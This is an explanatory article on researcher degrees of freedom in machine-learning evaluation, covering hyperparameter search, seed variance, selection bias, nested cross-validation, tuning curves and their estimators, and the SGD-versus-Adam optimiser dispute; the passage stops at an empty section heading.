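# Researcher degrees of freedom in machine-learning evaluation: hyperparameter choice, seeds and multiverse analysis

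## Configurations, grids, seeds and the choices behind a reported result

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in a study that researchers could reasonably have made differently. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can produce false findings without fraud by trying several defensible ways of collecting and analysing data, then reporting the one that worked. A similar problem arises in machine learning. A published result, such as a finding that a new training method classifies images more accurately than an old one, usually rests on one combination of settings out of dozens or thousands that the researchers tried or might have tried. Another combination could have given a lower score, a different winner or no effect. Researchers study the problem in several ways, from proofs about the best of many noisy scores to multiverse analyses, which run a study under many reasonable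 combinations of choices and report every result.

### Training, tuning and chance

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples. Hyperparameters are settings that must be chosen before training starts and that training does not learn. The learning rate sets the size of each step, the batch size is the number of examples used for each step, and weight decay pulls the parameters toward zero. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe the process as two nested loops, in which the inner loop trains the model and the outer loop searches for the hyperparameters whose trained model does best on new examples from the same source.

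The two loops need different data. A model usually does better on the examples it learned from than on new ones, so researchers compare hyperparameters on a separate validation set (also called a development set). The search keeps the configuration that scores highest on that set, so the winning score tends to overstate performance on new data. Researchers therefore need a third portion, the test set, which should play no part in any choice. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) allows only the single chosen configuration to be evaluated on the test set, because picking the best test score amounts to peeking and biases the estimate.

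A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the settings of an experiment. A team might want to try five learning rates (0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01), four batch sizes (32, 64, 128 and 256) and three weight decays (0, 0.0001 and 0.01). Grid search trains a model with each of the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 configurations. The team will normally report the score of only one in its paper, and readers won't know about the other 59 unless the team mentions them.

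Random search draws configurations from stated distributions instead, for example a learning rate anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01. With either method, somebody still has to choose the search space (the configurations that the search may try) and the tuning budget (how many it tries, or how much compute it uses). Google's guide to tuning, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, calls a search space suspicious if its best point lies close to the boundary. If a team's best learning rate is 0.01, the top of its range, 0.03 might have been better, but the search didn't test it. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) had 31 people tune the same network and found a strong positive correlation between their experience and the final performance.

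Chance also affects the trained model, because training usually starts from random initial weights and goes through the examples in random order. These choices come from a random number generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. The same configuration therefore gives a different model when the seed changes. Training each of the 60 configurations with five seeds would take 300 runs.

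### Choices outside the grid

Evaluation brings in further choices that a grid of hyperparameters does not list, especially where the system under test is a language model:

- Prompt wording: the exact text in which the model receives its task.
- Decoding temperature: how much chance enters when the model picks each next word.
- Metric: accuracy, win rate against another model, the share of problems solved within k attempts, and so on.
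- Stopping point: the moment in training at which the researchers take the score, often the best moment.
- Success threshold: how good an answer must be before it counts as a success.

This list is far from complete. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, catalogues about thirty such choices, including how many words a model may use on a problem and what to do when it refuses to answer. Even prompt wording can affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two language models judge answers using two prompts that differed in style but not in meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample was small (ten questions, two judges), but *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the ranking of text-generation methods varied with the prompt template, so much that a method's apparent gain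 may come from the template.

All these choices multiply. Three prompts, two temperatures and two metrics turn the team's 60 configurations into 720.

### What psychologists learned about flexible analysis

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn popularised the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They meant the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. Researchers rarely settle all of these beforehand. They explore alternatives and report what reached statistical significance, which by convention means a result that would turn up at most 5% of the time if there were no effect.

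To show how far this can go, they produced statistically significant evidence for an impossible effect, that listening to a song makes people younger. Their first write-up described 20 students who listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = .040). Every statement in the write-up was true, but it left out much of the study. The full account had 34 students, a third song, many other questions, and a check of the results after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was smaller and far from significant (p = .33).

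Simmons and colleagues also simulated how often such choices produce false positives, using random data that contained no effect. A researcher who can choose between two outcome measures or their average finds a "significant" result 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The rate is 7.7% for a researcher who collects ten more observations per group when the first test fails, 11.7% for one who can choose to control for gender, and 12.6% for one who can choose to drop one of three conditions. A researcher who uses all four freedoms gets a false positive 60.7% of the time. Testing after every new observation, from 10 per group up to 50, alone gives a rate of 22%.

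The mechanism the psychologists describe also applies to the team with its grid, but their percentages don't carry over. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, treat searching over hyperparameters for a desired result as the same mistake as repeatedly going back to the data for one. Sixty independent tests at the 5% level would yield at least one false positive about 95% of the time. That figure is suggestive, but a grid of 60 configurations offers fewer than 60 separate chances of a false positive because neighbouring configurations tend to give similar scores, and a properly used test set blocks many of those chances.

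It would be natural to conclude that a researcher who ran only one analysis is safe. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue otherwise. Write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the choices in the analysis and $T$ for the resulting test. They distinguish four procedures:

1. The researcher computes the only test there is, $T(y)$.
2. The researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data and computes $T(y;\phi)$.
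3. The researcher computes one test, but different data would have led to a different one: $T(y;\phi(y))$.
4. The researcher computes many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think that many researchers follow the third procedure, hear themselves accused of the fourth, and defend themselves as if they had followed the second. So they came to regret the word "fishing", which suggests a deliberate hunt that they do not believe is common. An analysis that nobody ran still matters because a p-value describes what would happen over repetitions of the study with no real effect present. In some of those repetitions, the data would have led researchers to another reasonable analysis, with its own chance of a false positive. Their example is a theory that Democrats and Republicans do differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its context is health care or the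 military. A pattern among men only would fit the theory (men are more ideological, one might say), but so would a pattern among women only.

The same thing can happen in machine learning with a single training run. A team trains its new method once, at the default settings, beats the baseline (the existing method it competes with) and writes the paper. If the method had lost, the team would have lowered the learning rate and tried again, and most colleagues would have found that sensible. The team therefore had a better chance of a win than a single run suggests, but even a complete log of the experiment would record only the one run.

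### Three questions about one result

Suppose the team reports 84% accuracy for its new method and 82% for the baseline. Readers may have three doubts about this result, and resolving one does not resolve the others.

One doubt is whether the reported score of 84 is itself too high. The usual cause is selection bias, the amount by which the best observed score overstates the true performance of the configuration that produced it. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) measures this bias in its purest form, where a researcher tries several seeds and reports the best. The best of 10 seeds overstates AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 seeds by 0.026. The inflation shrinks as data sets grow and is practically gone at 5,000 examples. A fresh test set, used once, resolves this doubt.

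A fresh test set cannot show whether a different hyperparameter search would reverse the comparison. Both scores can be accurate even if the baseline's search space was badly chosen, and with the same 60 configurations the baseline might have reached 85%. Cooper and colleagues make the general point that searching one part of the space can lead to the conclusion that one algorithm beats another, while searching a different part can lead to the opposite conclusion. Statistical significance does not prevent this, since both contradictory results can be significant.

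An effect found at one setting may not appear at other reasonable ones. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. The design crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from negative values (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. A researcher could have selected specifications that show human-like anchoring in three different model families and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really anchor. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences between models rather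 than a weakness of the method. Still, a single specification is not enough to support the general claim that language models show anchoring.

The second and third doubts are easy to confuse. Suppose the team tunes both methods over the same 60 configurations. The new method's best result beats the baseline's best, but the new method loses in 50 of the 60 matched pairs. The team can still claim that the new method does better when both are tuned, but not make the unqualified claim that it improves accuracy.

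### A model to use or a claim about a method

Whether any of this matters depends on what the grid is for. Google takes the aim of machine-learning development to be the most useful deployed model. For someone with that aim, training 60 models and keeping the best is exactly right. Nobody will ever run the other 59, so it makes no difference that they were worse. The one remaining need is an honest estimate for the model that goes into service. (Google does warn against adopting a change because of one lucky configuration, mostly because it adds needless complexity.)

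A research paper normally claims something else. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, make the difference precise. Let $\hat f_n$ be the model that an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces from $n$ training examples. Its risk $R_P(\hat f_n)$ is its expected loss on new data from the source $P$. The risk of the algorithm is the average of that quantity over all the training sets, and all the seeds, that might have come up:

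$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_P(\hat f_n)\right].$$

Someone who will deploy the model needs the first quantity, which can be estimated with a reasonable amount of spare data. Proposing a new method implicitly claims that it will do well on other data sets too, which requires the second quantity, and that is much harder to estimate. Luo and Barber prove that no test that treats the algorithm as a black box can be very informative about it unless the available data amount to many times $n$. They define an algorithm as any rule that turns data into a model, so "train 60 configurations and keep the best on validation data" would count as one. Even a perfect estimate of that rule's risk would not show whether the method also works at settings outside the rule.

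Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, show that a better trained model is not enough to establish a better method. They compared a neural network for labelling text with itself, using the same code and configuration but different seeds. For each side of the comparison, they trained 50 models and selected the one with the best development score, as a careful team would. On a standard task, finding names in English news text, the two selected models differed significantly in about 22% of comparisons, where 5% would be acceptable. The significance test was not at fault, since one model may really have been better than the other, and so the right one to deploy. But the difference could not show that one method was better, because both models came from the same method.

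Google's guide separates the two uses by sorting the hyperparameters in each experiment into three groups. Scientific ones are those whose effect is being measured, nuisance ones need separate tuning for each value of the scientific ones, and fixed ones stay constant, which adds a caveat to the conclusion. For the team, the scientific choice is new method or baseline, and learning rate, batch size and weight decay are nuisances. A fair comparison therefore needs one grid for each method, 120 configurations in all. If the team saves money by fixing the batch size at 64, the comparison only supports conclusions about that batch size.

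Two well-searched grids support the conclusion that the new method comes out ahead with a particular search space and budget. That is useful, and may be all many readers want, but it is narrower than what papers tend to claim. A common remedy is to ask authors to describe how they selected their configuration, and Bell and Kampman grant that this can raise confidence in the result. But they picture a study as a decision tree with a separate set of results at every leaf, and a full description of the route to one leaf does not show the results at the others.

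## What the best score of a search measures

Suppose the choice among the 60 configurations in the team's grid makes no difference, and every model would classify exactly 80% of new images correctly. The team scores each model on a validation set of 1,000 images, and the score depends partly on which images happen to be in that set. A score will therefore typically differ from 80% by about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or 1.26 percentage points (the standard error). The team keeps the highest of the 60 scores.

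Write $V$ for the score of one configuration and $F(v) = P(V \le v)$ for the chance that it comes out at $v$ or below. The best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are. If the scores are independent, the chances multiply:

$$P(\max \le v) = F(v)^n.$$

A single configuration has about a 94% chance of scoring 82% or less, so the probability that all 60 do is $0.943^{60}$, or about 3%. The team will therefore almost certainly see at least one score above 82%. The expected maximum, which is the average best score over many repetitions of the search, is about 82.9%. Since no configuration is better than any other, the 2.9 points above the true accuracy of 80% are entirely selection bias.

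The bias grows slowly with the number of trials, meaning configurations trained and scored. Doubling the grid to 120 trials would add only about 0.3 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the validation set's size, so using 10,000 images would cut it from 2.9 points to 0.9.

If the baseline also has a true accuracy of 80% but gets only five trials, its expected best score is about 81.5%. The new method then leads by nearly one and a half points, only because the team tried it more often.

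The settings in a real grid differ in true accuracy, which reduces the selection bias. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the noise. The best of 60 scores then averages about 84.1%, and on average half of its lead over 80% is real, so the winner's true accuracy is about 82.1%. The selection bias is therefore roughly two points, compared with 2.9 when all settings are equally accurate. For the same amount of noise, the bias shrinks further as the true accuracies vary more.

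### Errors that configurations share

The formula $F(v)^n$ treats the chance variation in each score as independent, but the 60 models are all tested on the same 1,000 images. If many of those images happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so a configuration can stand out by chance only through variation it does not share with the others.

The size of the effect depends on how often two models agree, meaning that both get an image right or both get it wrong. For models with the same error rate $p$ that agree on a fraction $\eta$ of images, the correlation between their scores is

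$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1-\eta}{2p(1-p)},$$

and the expected selection bias shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Two models with 20% error and unrelated mistakes would agree on 68% of images. If the team's models agree on 85%, the expected best score falls from 82.9% to 82.0%, and at 95% agreement it falls to 81.2%.

Agreement of 85% is realistic. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, and found average agreement of 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. The researchers also trained 320 networks in a random search on the smaller CIFAR-10 benchmark, and these also agreed far more than expected from their accuracy alone. They offer this similarity as one reason why new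 test sets for the two benchmarks revealed little over-fitting after years of reuse of the original ones. All their evidence comes from image classification, and they leave open whether other tasks behave the same way.

If nobody looks at the scores along the way, a standard calculation for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images allows about 257,000 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Taking agreement between the models into account multiplies that number by four. The guarantee is much weaker for a researcher who uses earlier scores to pick each new configuration. With $k$ models and $n$ examples, the worst-case error then grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. For 60 models and 1,000 examples, that is 0.24 against 0.06, ignoring constants.

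*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence consistent with the slow growth of the maximum. It tuned models directly on test data with 30 random trials per search, and a follow-up with 100 trials on one small dataset made no meaningful difference to the over-fitting. But the paper acknowledges that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, and that a single search doesn't reproduce the effect of a whole field reusing the same benchmark for years.

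### What a fresh test set corrects

Scoring the winner once on new examples removes the selection bias from its score. In the example where every configuration is equally good, both methods' scores drop to 80% on average, and the new method's lead disappears.

The team is still left with whichever configuration it chose, and noise in the validation scores can make it choose badly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate these two problems. They follow the incumbent, the configuration with the best validation score so far, through a search. A gap between the incumbent's validation error and its true error is the familiar inflation. Overtuning is something else: the final incumbent has a higher true error than an earlier one that the search discarded. If $\lambda^*_t$ is the incumbent after $t$ trials, the overtuning is

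$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}).$$

Suppose successive incumbents have true errors of 20%, 17% and 18%. The search has overtuned by one point and lost a third of its earlier three-point improvement. If the last incumbent's error were 21%, it would be worse than the first configuration tried, a case Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of searches. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning and about 10% showed severe overtuning. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches that barely improved on their starting point, because the relative measure does not work for them. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of all searches. In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches on small and medium datasets, longer searches raised the odds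 of overtuning, though the effect levelled off. Having more data and averaging the validation score over repeated splits both lowered the odds. Schneider and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reserving a second validation set for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search.

Very long searches can even lower average performance. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment on tabular data in which models were chosen from increasingly large random sets of configurations. The chosen models' average score peaked at 0.50–0.53 with 500 to 750 configurations and fell slightly to 0.49–0.51 with 4,000.

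A fresh test set does not correct for unequal tuning budgets either. In the earlier grid, true accuracies vary by 1.26 points. If the baseline's configurations vary in exactly the same way, the new method's winner from 60 trials has a true accuracy of about 82.1%, and the baseline's winner from five trials has about 81.0%. The new method still leads by about a point on fresh data, and its chosen model really is better. But this lead is no evidence that the method is better, because the two methods are identical by construction.

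A test set gives an unbiased score for the configuration that the team chose, which may not be the best of the 60. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) argues that, in most cases of interest, no generally unbiased estimator exists for the true score of the best one, because a reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, while the true maximum has a kink wherever one option overtakes another, and nobody can locate the kinks without knowing the true scores.

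### Putting the search inside the evaluation

When data is scarce, a separate test set takes up examples that could be used for training. Researchers usually use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts (folds), train on four and score on the fifth, repeat until each fold has been used for scoring, and average the scores. Problems arise when they use the same folds both to choose hyperparameters and to report the result.

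Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. They worked mostly with kernel ridge regression, a classifier that in its basic form has only two hyperparameters, on 13 benchmark datasets. They compared tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with those settings to tuning afresh inside every fold. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. The largest gap was on breast-cancer data (26.3% error against 27.5%). On that dataset, three classifiers that were all evaluated properly differed by only about 0.2 points, so the choice of protocol could easily have decided which one looked best.

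The procedure that avoids this is nested cross-validation:

1. Split the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run the entire hyperparameter search on the remaining data, using an inner cross-validation to score each configuration.
3. Train the winning configuration on all of that remaining data.
4. Score it on the outer fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

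With five outer and five inner folds, nested cross-validation of the team's grid takes 5 × (60 × 5 + 1) = 1,505 training runs. The searches can acceptably choose different settings in different outer folds, because the average describes the procedure "search these 60 configurations and keep the best", not any one configuration. Cawley and Talbot argue that this procedure is the right thing to compare. If the choice of hyperparameters affects error as much as the choice of algorithm does, an algorithm's performance can't be separated from the search that tunes it.

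Cawley and Talbot's other, subtler example is a widely used protocol for these 13 datasets. It tuned a classifier on only the first five of up to 100 splits, took the median of the five chosen values for each hyperparameter, and used those medians on every split. The three classifiers were practically tied when evaluated properly, but when Cawley and Talbot applied the median protocol to only one of them, that one scored significantly better than the other two.

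Part of the advantage came from tuning on examples that later appeared in test sets, but it persisted on synthetic data where no example was used twice. The median of five choices varies less than any single choice, so it hides the mistakes that a person tuning on one dataset would make. Fresh test data cannot correct for this, because the evaluation still tests a procedure that nobody would use.

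The same experiments show how extra hyperparameters can hurt. Cawley and Talbot compared a version of the classifier that has one scale for all input features with a more flexible version that has a separate scale for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. But the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version did on only one. On heart-disease data, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

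### The expected best score at every budget

Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate for one search with one budget. A reader who has a smaller budget, or who suspects the baseline had one, needs to know how the estimate would change. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. Later work calls the result a tuning curve.

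Repeating the whole search many times at each budget would take far too much compute. A single random search already contains the necessary information, because its scores are independent draws from one distribution and the formula $F(v)^n$ applies. Suppose five random trials gave validation scores of 70, 72, 75, 80 and 81, and we want to know what the best score of two trials would have been on average.

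1. Estimate $F(v)$ by the share of scores at or below $v$. For 72 this is 2/5.
2. Square it, because there are two trials. The chance that both score 72 or less is 4/25.
3. Subtract the same quantity for the next score down. For 70 it is 1/25, so the best of two is exactly 72 with probability 3/25.
4. Do this for every score. The probabilities are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25.
5. Multiply each score by its probability and add up.

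$$\frac{1\cdot 70 + 3\cdot 72 + 5\cdot 75 + 7\cdot 80 + 9\cdot 81}{25} = 78.0$$

The calculation needs no further training, only the scores that researchers usually throw away. (Only 10% of the 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled even gave the number of trials.)

Their first case compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a convolutional neural network at sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Each model had 50 random trials. The best network reached 40.5% accuracy on validation data and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so the network would conventionally have been reported as better. But the tuning curves cross at about 10 trials, and logistic regression has the higher expected score when there are fewer trials than that.

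Comparing the models by number of trials favors the network here, because each of its trials takes longer. One logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor and one network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so all 50 logistic regressions took about as long as two networks. If the budget were measured in seconds instead of trials, the network would overtake logistic regression later.

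Their second case measured the budget in time and compared ways of turning words into numbers for a classifier. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers. ELMo computes the numbers from the surrounding sentence with a language model, which researchers can either freeze or keep training for the task (fine-tuning). An earlier study had found that freezing ELMo works better than fine-tuning it. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion for budgets between about six hours and one day, but GloVe alone did best with less than two hours, and fine-tuned ELMo did best with ten days. The earlier finding was correct for a certain budget, but its readers had no reason to think it depended on the budget.

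They also did the reverse calculation, estimating how many trials it would take for the expected best score to match a published one. For four models in a paper on textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the estimates ranged from 2 to 20 trials. For a well-known question-answering model, the estimate was 55 trials, or 18 days of computing on a graphics card, though the original paper mentioned no such search. The model's developers may have tuned it by hand and needed fewer runs, so these figures estimate how many trials a newcomer would need, not how many were actually run.

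The ranking of algorithms can still depend on the search budget after their best scores have levelled off. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports 200-trial searches for each pairing of a control algorithm with a dataset. Most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms' ranking remained sensitive to the budget after that.

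When two budgets differ and no curves are available, Dodge and colleagues suggest accepting a win by the method with the smaller budget, since more tuning would only help that method (overtuning aside). If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. This ambiguity applies to the team that ran 60 trials for its own method and five for the baseline.

### Which estimator to use

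The calculation that gave 78.0 produces estimates that are slightly too low on average. It in effect draws two scores from the five with replacement, so 5 of the 25 possible draws pick the same run twice, and the "best of two" is then just that run's score. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is biased downwards for any budget above one trial, except when scores do not vary. They proposed averaging the maximum over subsets of distinct runs instead. The five scores form ten distinct pairs, whose maxima are 72 once, 75 twice, 80 three times and 81 four times, and the average is 78.6.

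The five researchers behind *Show Your Work* answered in Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They added a third estimator, which allows repeats but ignores order, so that the pair (70, 72) counts once and not twice. It is even more biased. For the five scores, the estimators give these curves:

| Trials | Ordered draws with repeats (2019) | Distinct subsets (2020) | Unordered draws with repeats (2021) |
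|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 79.6 |

In simulations with 30 trials per search, the unbiased estimator varied most from one search to the next, and the new third estimator varied least. The 2019 estimator had the smallest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

Dodge and colleagues then ran 100 trials each for a convolutional network and a simpler linear model. The network scored higher on all three estimators. They drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from these results and counted how often each estimator ranked the wrong model first at the full budget. The unbiased estimator did so most often. At the full budget, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed (81.0 in the table), so their result is also evidence against the ordinary practice of comparing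 two best scores. They recommend the 2019 estimator.

Tang and colleagues give a counterexample from document classification. With searches of 25 trials, the average 2019 estimate ranked a simple network above a recurrent one for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the recurrent network was actually better at those budgets. Bias can cause a wrong ranking when it affects the two methods unequally.

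The choice between estimators matters less than either paper suggests. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) used data from the same two networks. In one sample of 25 trials, the recurrent network overtook the simple one after 20 trials by the 2019 estimator and after 13 by the unbiased one. In another sample of 25 trials, it never overtook the simple one by either estimator. Neither estimate came with a measure of how far the whole curve might be off.

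### Confidence bands

The standard way to estimate uncertainty in the expected maximum score is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and measures how much the result varies. Tang and colleagues found that it fails here. They used 50 trials to build intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but once the budget reached 20 trials, the intervals contained it only about 70% of the time. The bootstrap fails because the expected maximum depends on the very best configurations, and resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one already observed.

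Lourie and colleagues found a way around this by bounding the distribution $F$ first and converting the bounds afterwards:

1. Run $n$ random trials and sort the scores.
2. Find limits for $F$ at each score. If scores are continuous, the value of $F$ at the $i$-th lowest of $n$ scores follows a known distribution, Beta($i$, $n+1-i$), whatever the model or the task.
3. Widen the limits until all of them hold at once with the chosen confidence.
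4. Fill in between the scores, using the fact that $F$ never decreases.
5. Raise both limits to the power $k$, which gives limits on the distribution of the best of $k$ trials.
6. Read off the median of each limit, the score at which it reaches one half.

The resulting band contains the entire median tuning curve with exactly the stated probability, at any sample size. They confirmed this in simulations modelled on 1,024 real trials for each of two language models. They prefer the median to the mean because it is easy to interpret (half of all searches do better and half do worse) and because a tiny chance of an enormous score can change the mean by any amount. As a rule of thumb for comparisons, they suggest calling the evidence strong if the two bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other's central estimate, and weak if only one does. By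 that rule, 48 trials of each model were enough for strong evidence, at 80% confidence, that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor DeBERTa at every budget.

The shape of the limits on $F$ strongly affects how informative the band is. A simpler and better-known method than the Beta limits puts the same margin above and below the estimated $F$ everywhere. With 48 trials and 80% confidence, the margin is 0.155, so up to 15.5% of configurations could beat everything seen so far. Since $0.845^k$ is below one half for $k \geq 5$, the upper edge of the band is uninformative from the fifth trial on. The Beta limits are narrower at the extremes, and the upper edge they give stays informative for about eight trials.

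Eight out of 48 is still not much. Lourie and colleagues estimate that bounding the curve for the first $k$ trials at 80% confidence takes about $6.25k$ trials. The team would therefore need about 375 trials for each method to bound the curve up to its budget of 60. Few teams will run that many, and most published comparisons use far fewer.

### Extrapolating from a short search

A stronger assumption can stand in for some of the missing trials. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that error as a function of the hyperparameters has the shape of a smooth bowl near its lowest point. (They work with error or loss, so lower is better.)

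At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero, so error rises with the square of the distance from the best setting. All configurations with error below $y$ then lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{y-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the lowest possible error. If $\gamma$ hyperparameters matter, the volume of that region grows like the distance to the power $\gamma$, and random search lands in it in proportion to its volume. This gives

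$$F(y) = \left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},$$

where $\beta$ sets how thinly the trials are spread near the optimum. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, for the effect of seeds, gives what they call the noisy quadratic distribution. Fitting it to the better scores of a search yields all four numbers.

The effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, determines how quickly a search improves with more trials. Ignoring noise, the gap between the best error found and the lowest possible error shrinks like $k^{-2/\gamma}$ after $k$ trials. Doubling the number of trials therefore halves the gap when $\gamma$ is 2, but removes only about a fifth of it when $\gamma$ is 6.

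They tested the model with 1,024 training runs in each of three settings: a small language model trained from scratch, DeBERTaV3 adapted to a language task, and an image classifier. The fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence bands throughout, and the bowl covered between 34% and 57% of the scores, so it extended far beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the optimum. They also retrained eight of the image classifier's configurations 128 times each. Scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration, and their spread was constant across the better ones, which supported the assumption about noise.

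In a trial with only 48 runs per setting, the bands that assume no particular shape gave no upper limit on performance beyond eight trials, while the bands from the noisy quadratic extended past all 48. However, the user has to decide where the quadratic region begins, and Lourie and colleagues did so by eye, from a plot of the scores. Someone else might choose a different starting point and get a different extrapolation, so the method introduces another researcher degree of freedom.

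### Search spaces, search methods and validation luck

A tuning curve describes a method together with a search space. Suppose 10% of the configurations in the team's space reach 84%. Seven random trials then have a better than even chance of finding one. If the team had doubled the ranges of two hyperparameters and the added regions contained nothing good, the share would fall to 2.5%, and the team would need 28 trials for the same chance. The curve would climb a quarter as fast, even though the method and its best setting were unchanged.

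In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess search spaces for models whose original papers gave none, and that other guesses could have made those models look better or worse in their curves. Giving each model the same number of trials does not make a comparison fair either, because logistic regression and the convolutional network have different hyperparameters. Years of other people's experience have also narrowed the ranges for popular models, and nobody can count that experience as trials. Lourie and colleagues chose their search spaces by intuition and past experience, on the grounds that people will tune the models this way in practice.

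The mathematics also requires trials to be independent draws from one distribution, which in practice means random search. But people often tune by hand, adjusting settings after looking at the last result, and Bayesian optimisation automates this by using earlier scores to pick the next configuration. The scores from such a search are not interchangeable, so shuffling them does not show what a shorter search would have given. A team that tuned by hand would have to run a separate random search to draw the curve, which would then describe that search rather than the team's own.

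Finally, the tuning curve normally plots validation scores, so it contains the selection bias described at the start of this section. For the grid in which every configuration is truly 80% accurate, independent scores would give a curve that rises from 80% at one trial to 81.5% at five and 82.9% at 60, even though tuning achieves nothing. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing a configuration by validation score at each budget and plotting its score on separate test data, which would give a flat line at 80% here. The curve's height and slope would still depend on the hyperparameter ranges set before the first trial.

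## How two careful searches can reach opposite conclusions

The ranges that researchers set before a search can also decide which of two methods wins. The best-known example is a dispute about optimisers, the algorithms that change a network's parameters during training. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which at each step uses a small batch of examples to calculate the gradient (how steeply the loss changes with each parameter). It then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to its gradient. Momentum SGD, or heavy ball, follows a decaying sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp give each parameter its own step size, based on how large its recent gradients were.

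### SGD beats Adam on a learning-rate grid

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) concluded that adaptive methods, including Adam, which was already the default in many deep-learning frameworks, do worse on new data than SGD. They compared optimisers on four tasks and ran each experiment five times. On one task, classifying CIFAR-10 images with a VGG network, SGD had a test error of 7.65% (± 0.14), compared with 9.60% (± 0.19) for RMSProp, the best adaptive method.

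They tuned each optimiser carefully, starting with about five learning rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale and adding more whenever the best one was at the edge of the grid. They also tuned the learning rate's decay during training. They left the other hyperparameters at their defaults because a full grid search would have taken too much computation and because, in their experience, the learning rate and its decay mattered most. One of these defaults was ε, a tiny constant in Adam's formula that they thought served only to keep the calculation well defined.

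### How Adam can imitate momentum SGD

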